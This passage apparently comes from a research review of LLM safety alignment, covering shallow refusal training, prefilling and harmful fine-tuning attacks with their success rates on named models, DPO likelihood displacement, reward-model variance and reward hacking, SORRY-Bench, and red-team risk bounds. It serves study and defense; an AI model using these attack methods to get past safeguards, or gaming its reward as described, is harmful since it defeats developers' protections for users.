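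General helpfulness fell slightly, with Llama 2's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison. Since the intervention changed depth and little else, the table is better evidence that shallowness causes fragility than the divergence measurements, which show only that the two occur together. The table also shows the limits of this explanation. The largest gains came on the test that most resembled the new training. Attacks using optimized text still worked half as often as before, so they must exploit something besides the opening, and deliberate retraining on harmful data still removed most of the protection.

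Meta had not published the data or procedure for Llama 2's safety training, so the team could not repeat it from the start. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished model on their examples, though they suspected that including those examples in the original training would work better.

### Holding the first tokens in place

Their other remedy is for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. It replaces the usual training objective with one that resists change at the start of the answer. Write p₀ for the probability that the original safety-trained model gives to token yₜ of the customer's desired answer, and p for the probability that the model being tuned gives it. The new loss for one answer is

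−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln(p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original model at token position *t*. When βₜ is close to zero, the loss behaves like the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The team chose 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, the quantity that determines each update. It equals the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by a weight,

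wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ × ln(p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ))).

At the start p equals p₀ and every weight is 1. If training raises a token's probability tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, its weight falls to 2/(1 + 10^βₜ). At the third token, where β is 2, the weight is 2/101, so further training has only 2% of its normal strength. The figure is 48% for the first token and 89% for one in the middle of the answer. Training on the customer's data can therefore keep changing what the model says while having less and less effect on how the answer opens.

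With this loss, Llama 2's harmfulness rate after training on 100 harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and Gemma's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The effect on performance depended on the model and the task. Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Gemma's score did not fall. It was important to concentrate the constraint on the first few tokens, because when the team set β to 2 at every position, Llama 2 stayed safe but solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems.

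For honest customers, though, most of the benefit came from warm-up, a common practice in which training begins with very small updates and enlarges them, in this case over ten steps. The team used it because every weight starts at 1, so the new loss offers no protection in the first few updates. Their main comparison used warm-up with the new loss but not with the ordinary one. An appendix separates the effects of warm-up and the new loss.

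| Llama 2 fine-tuned on | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | New loss | New loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Qi and colleagues concluded that the new loss accounts for most of the improvement, which is true for the harmful examples. On the two ordinary datasets, however, warm-up alone did nearly as well as warm-up and the new loss together, as one would expect if the harm happens in the first ten updates. A customer with innocent data could therefore have avoided most of the damage to Llama 2 by using warm-up, which standard training software already offers. The new loss is worth adding to protect against customers who mean harm, and only when the company runs the training.

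### Is deeper enough?

Two years later, a group centered on the University of Southampton gave a mathematical explanation for the shortcut. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a model's tendency to continue as it began. (This is Bochen Lyu, not the Kaifeng Lyu who worked on the Princeton studies.) Suppose that after the first few words of a refusal, the base model already gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. The model then has little left to learn at those positions, and the authors prove that training's influence there is at most C√(2ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. If ε is 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C, so nearly all the learning must happen earlier.

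Real models are much less certain than that. The researchers considered probabilities of about 0.5 high for open-ended text, and at ε = 0.5 the bound equals C and rules nothing out. They say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption. The theory offers a plausible reason why training would favor the opening tokens, but it cannot yet predict how shallow a particular model's safety training will be.

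Lyu and colleagues also argued that depth is the wrong target. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening, then tested it with a harmful passage placed partway through a refusal. It went on to give harmful answers in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, compared with 77% to 86% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Training on such interruptions lowered the rate to between 3% and 6%. Their version of the Princeton remedy always used 50-token openings, while the original varied the length, so their results may understate how well the original works. Their objection still holds, because a model that learns to recover at the start of an answer does not necessarily learn to recover later in it.

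The Princeton remedy also works less well when more of a harmful answer is already in place. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a Gemma-2-9B model that had received the remedy. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases across four test sets. The original model almost never refused, but these rates were still well below those at shallow depths. After 50 updates on Alpaca, refusals at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The deepened Llama 2 had held up well under ordinary fine-tuning in the Princeton tests, but those tests used plain requests. The ability to stop partway through a harmful answer appears to be more fragile than the ability to refuse at the outset.

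More encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether its answer so far was harmful. They read this activity by periodically inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Using the classifier to stop harmful answers worked almost 100% of the time at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, and more than 99% of the time at 100 tokens after 1,000 updates on Alpaca. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, and false alarms on harmless requests were rare. So the model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful answers at depths where the model fails to refuse. However, the classifier is a monitor attached to the model, so anyone running a downloaded copy can switch it off. It also needs access to the model's internals and may let a few harmful tokens through before it acts.

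Other researchers have changed the training itself so that it affects later tokens more. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and presented the pairs in three stages from easy to hard. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in a set of harmful answers. Over the first 128 tokens, the total reduction was about three times that of standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction per token was 9.0 nats, compared with 3.3 for standard training, so a typical token became about 8,000 times less likely instead of 27 times.

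Behavior improved less than those figures suggest. With a harmful opening in place, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for LLaMA-3-8B. Making one harmful answer improbable still leaves others the model could give. Kumar and colleagues used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from copies whose safeguards others had removed. The normal releases were already quite safe, so they had little room to improve.

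### Reasoning models and newer systems

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the core of it from the 2023 model Llama 2. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei, is the widest check on newer models. It compared 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters under several kinds of attack. The three safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. All three are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

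Reasoning gives a model time to recover from a harmful opening, which is the skill the Princeton remedy tries to teach. Under the strongest forced openings, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to 35.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, when it did not reason at length, and to none when it did. But models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 were among the least safe in the comparison, and the ordinary version of Mistral's Ministral-3 was safer than the reasoning version. The developers of the safest models may also have put more effort into safety training, and a comparison of finished models cannot separate the effect of that effort from the effect of reasoning.

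Forced openings still worked against many systems released in 2025. On AdvBench, they raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 75.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. They had no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which stayed at 0.2%, and little on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 1.9% to 3.5%.

The Claude result is the more informative of these two low figures because Anthropic's service officially let customers supply the start of an answer. For GPT-5.2, the researchers had to adapt the same message format, and the model may not have treated the supplied text as the start of its own answer. Even the Claude result may not hold for longer openings. Li and colleagues supplied a short statement of willingness to help. Zhang and colleagues supplied the harmful answer itself, and after 100 tokens of it the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 refused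 less than a quarter of the time.

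## Preference training and the measurement of risk, 2024 to 2026

Preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of a request and two answers, with the better answer labeled. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to make them refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning that damaged safety in 2023 had goals other than safety, such as following instructions. In 2024, PLI researchers found that preference training could make a model refuse less often even when the only goal was to make it refuse more often.

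### How a preferred answer becomes less likely

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which is cheaper because it trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The DPO loss for one comparison is

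L = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns an answer probability p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it p₀. Larger values of the constant β keep the model closer to that copy.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.40 and β is 0.1. If the preferred answer drops to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Their combined probability drops from 0.80 to about 0.10, and the difference goes to answers that were not part of the comparison.

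Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Five of the six authors, including Chen and Arora, listed PLI as their affiliation. Earlier researchers had noticed the effect and blamed complications such as long answers or large datasets. The PLI team removed those complications by training a model on a single request, which asked whether it agreed with a statement and had one-word answers.

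| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |

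In the first row the displacement is harmless, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the others, training a model to prefer one of two similar words made words with the opposite meaning more likely. The table gives the largest falls at any point in training, averaged over ten runs, so some may not have lasted. When the team skipped the supervised training that usually comes first, Gemma-2B moved toward "Yes" within five updates, but by the 25th nearly all the probability was on "No".

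A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. The better a token's list lines up with the hidden embedding, the more likely the token. DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each word has a list of two numbers, for how negative and how emphatic it is, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The push is "No" minus "Never", or (−1, −1). Multiplying each number in the push by the matching number in a word's list and adding the results gives the change in that word's score, which is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. If the words' lists stay fixed and "Yes" starts out more likely than "Never",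 the probability of "No" falls. In Gemma-2B, the part of the real push along "No" had a length of only 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Safety-trained models nearly always open their refusals with the same few words, so two refusals are even more alike than "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the team marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the team used a reward model to pick the better one.

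After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training cannot explain these drops.

To find the comparisons responsible, the team derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

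CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The team trained three models on sets of 512 general comparisons with different scores, and the higher the scores, the more probability the preferred answers lost. Counting the differences in wording did not predict the loss.

Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score, so the team adjusted it for length when filtering the refusal data. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest adjusted scores raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the team kept more than that. In most of the discarded comparisons, both answers refused or both complied, so a developer without access to a model's hidden embeddings might get some of the benefit by dropping such pairs.

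Filtering reduced the displacement but did not eliminate it. The log-probability of Llama-3's preferred answers fell by an average of 27.7 nats with filtering and 48.1 without it. Since refusals still increased, much of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Adding an ordinary supervised term to the loss made the preferred answers more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did. A developer who monitored only the probability of the preferred answers would therefore have chosen the less effective remedy.

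DPO poses the greatest danger to safety when a developer takes a model that already refuses well and trains it further on its own answers, because most of the comparisons will then be between two refusals. The researchers did not claim that DPO usually harms safety, and developers have used it successfully for general instruction-following.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

RLHF relies on a reward model instead of comparing answers directly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone does not make a reward model good for training. All six authors listed PLI as their affiliation.

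Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. The researchers measured this with the reward variance,

Var = Σ p(y) × (r(y) − r̄)²,

where p(y) is the probability that the language model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and r̄ is the average score of the model's answers. Take a model that nearly always gives either a good answer or a mediocre one, and two reward models that rank its answers identically.

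| | Probability | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.499 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.252 | 0.004 |
| Initial push toward the good answer | | 0.25 | 0.006 |

The last row is p(y) × (r(y) − r̄) for the good answer, which is the gradient if the language model has one adjustable number per answer. Both reward models are perfectly accurate and use the full range from −1 to 1. The second uses nearly all of that range to separate nonsense from everything else, but the language model hardly ever writes nonsense, so the gradient for the good answer is about 42 times smaller with the second reward model than with the first.

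Razin and colleagues proved that the time RLHF needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as Var^(−1/3), where Var is the reward variance averaged over the training requests. In the example, this minimum time is about four times longer for the second reward model. They also proved, for a simplified language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, though the theorem does not show that such cases are typical.

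In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
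| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved Pythia's true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one less accurate reward model raised the true score faster than ArmoRM itself. This advantage faded in longer runs, and the true score could fall as Pythia learned to earn high rewards without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. Across the reward models, the gain in true score after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations agree with the theory, but they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to demonstrate the point.

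Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant increases their variance but also amplifies noise in the training signal, and it did not change the results in preliminary tests. Which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained, and the one with the highest variance was too inaccurate to produce the best answers. Developers should therefore test a reward model on answers from the language model they plan to train, instead of relying on a public ranking.

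Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A language model trained with DPO can serve as a reward model, because β × ln(p/p₀) gives every answer a score. Such models often ranked answers less accurately than reward models with a separate scoring layer, especially when the wording differed from the training data, because they relied more on superficial features of the words. Razin's *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment* lists 2025 papers by other groups that use variance to choose training requests or change how RLHF updates a model.

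### What SORRY-Bench measures

The requests in the refusal experiment came from SORRY-Bench, a test set that Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built to make refusal rates easier to compare. The Princeton authors, including Chen, listed the university, not PLI, as their affiliation. The team examined ten earlier test sets and found them lopsided, with nearly three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, from harassment to unqualified legal advice. The team rewrote all 440 requests in 20 ways, including in other languages and writing styles.

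Using people or a large model to judge whether each answer complies is expensive. The team labeled 7,040 answers by hand, trained several models on some of the labels and tested them on the rest. They measured the models' agreement with the hand labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. About 70% of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labeled every answer a refusal would be right about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

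| Judge | Kappa | Time for 440 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 260 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, untrained for judging | 53.9% | 18 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, trained for judging | 81.0% | 11 seconds |
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 37.3% | almost none |

A small trained judge thus matched a much larger one. The last row is a reason for caution about the failure rates Wei and colleagues reported, because those rates relied on such a search.

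Of the 56 models, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10% of requests, GPT-4o with 30%, and several Mistral models with more than half. Some differences reflected developers' policies more than safety failures. GPT-4o mostly gave advice on adult topics, which OpenAI had decided to allow, and nearly every model gave legal advice. The overall rate therefore mixes dangerous compliance with choices that many people would accept, so the scores for each category are more useful. When the team added persuasive arguments to the requests, GPT-4o's compliance rose to between 82% and 95%.

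SORRY-Bench is still useful in 2026 for comparing categories and for experiments on small open-weight models, whose refusal rates can still rise or fall noticeably. It is a poor way to rank the leading models. Its plain requests have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on them, and the safest models of 2025 already refused nearly all such requests in a similar test. It also covers only written answers, while many current models use tools to carry out long tasks. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists tool use and long interactions among the conditions in which current evaluations often fail.

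### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Even a perfect score on such a test proves little about rare failures. A model that complies with 26% of the requests in a category still has about a 5% chance of refusing all ten in the test. Refusing all 440 would be good evidence of a rate below 0.7%, if the requests were a random sample of what people ask. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million requests. Bandana Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the general rule that for a clean result to rule out a harm rate ten times lower, it takes ten times as many tests.

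Red-teaming, in which testers actively look for failures, finds more problems than a fixed list of tests, but the failures it finds also give only a lower bound on the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low, particularly when testers have little time or access.

The Schmidt Sciences page on Arora describes his project as a framework for measuring "upper-bound risk", based on theories of "skill emergence" and "LLM Metacognition". The foundation also lists a project on tests of compositional generalization, the ability to combine known skills in new ways, as an upper bound on safety risks. That listing names no investigator, but its description fits Arora's project.

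In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random combination of basic skills. In their theory, as a model grows and predicts text better, it improves at single skills and at combinations of them at the same time, including combinations absent from its training data. Making a model ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine. Small improvements in each skill can greatly improve performance on combinations. If skills fail independently, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds at five together 59% of the time, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time succeeds about as often at ten together.

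*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the theory into a test. The researchers, from PLI and Google DeepMind, listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. For each task, a model is given *k* skills and a topic, chosen at random, and must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. Another model grades the result, and people check a sample. With five skills there are about 7.9 billion possible tasks, so a model cannot have seen most of them. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to do a task with four skills.

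On Skill-Mix, most models in 2023 struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The team estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and topic in a way that its training data did not contain. OpenAI had not published that data, so the team based the estimate on how common the skills and topics are in other large collections of text. Some models that ranked above Llama-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix, which suggests that their developers had trained them for the leaderboard.

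*Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) studied metacognition, meaning a model's knowledge of its own skills. Didolkar and colleagues asked a model to name the skill that each mathematics problem required, then grouped solved examples by skill. Given a new problem, the model picked a skill and received the matching examples as a guide. Such a catalog could supply the list of skills that Skill-Mix needs in fields that lack one. Its reliability is uncertain, because it is still unclear whether models have real metacognition or only imitate it, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026).

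These could be used to derive an upper bound, but Arora and his colleagues do not appear to have published one. One plausible way to derive it would be to list the skills that a dangerous task requires, measure how many a model can combine, and conclude that the model cannot do tasks that need more. That argument would require several strong assumptions.

The list of skills would have to be complete, including any that the model uses but cannot name. The test would also have to draw out the model's full ability. Skill-Mix shows that this is hard, because some models gave much better answers when Yu and colleagues let them revise a first attempt. Retraining, tools and human help would have to add little to that ability, and users would have to be unable to split a task into steps that each need only a few skills.

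Average performance is also a weak guide to the worst case. A model that succeeds at only 1% of random combinations might still succeed at the one that matters, and someone with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts. Ability also improves less smoothly than the theory might suggest. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that neural networks combine skills better as data and model size grow, but noted that even the most capable models still fail often. An evaluator cannot safely infer from one such failure that a model cannot do a harder task.

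An upper bound on ability also becomes less useful as models improve. If a model can combine every skill that a dangerous task requires, the bound no longer rules the task out, and safety depends on the model's safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might then bound the risk. It combines tests of the safeguards with an estimate of how much help misusers would get despite them, and assumes that the developer will correct a deployment within a month of finding that the risk is too high. This bound can apply to a very capable model, but it depends on good red-teaming, a dependence that Arora's approach might reduce.
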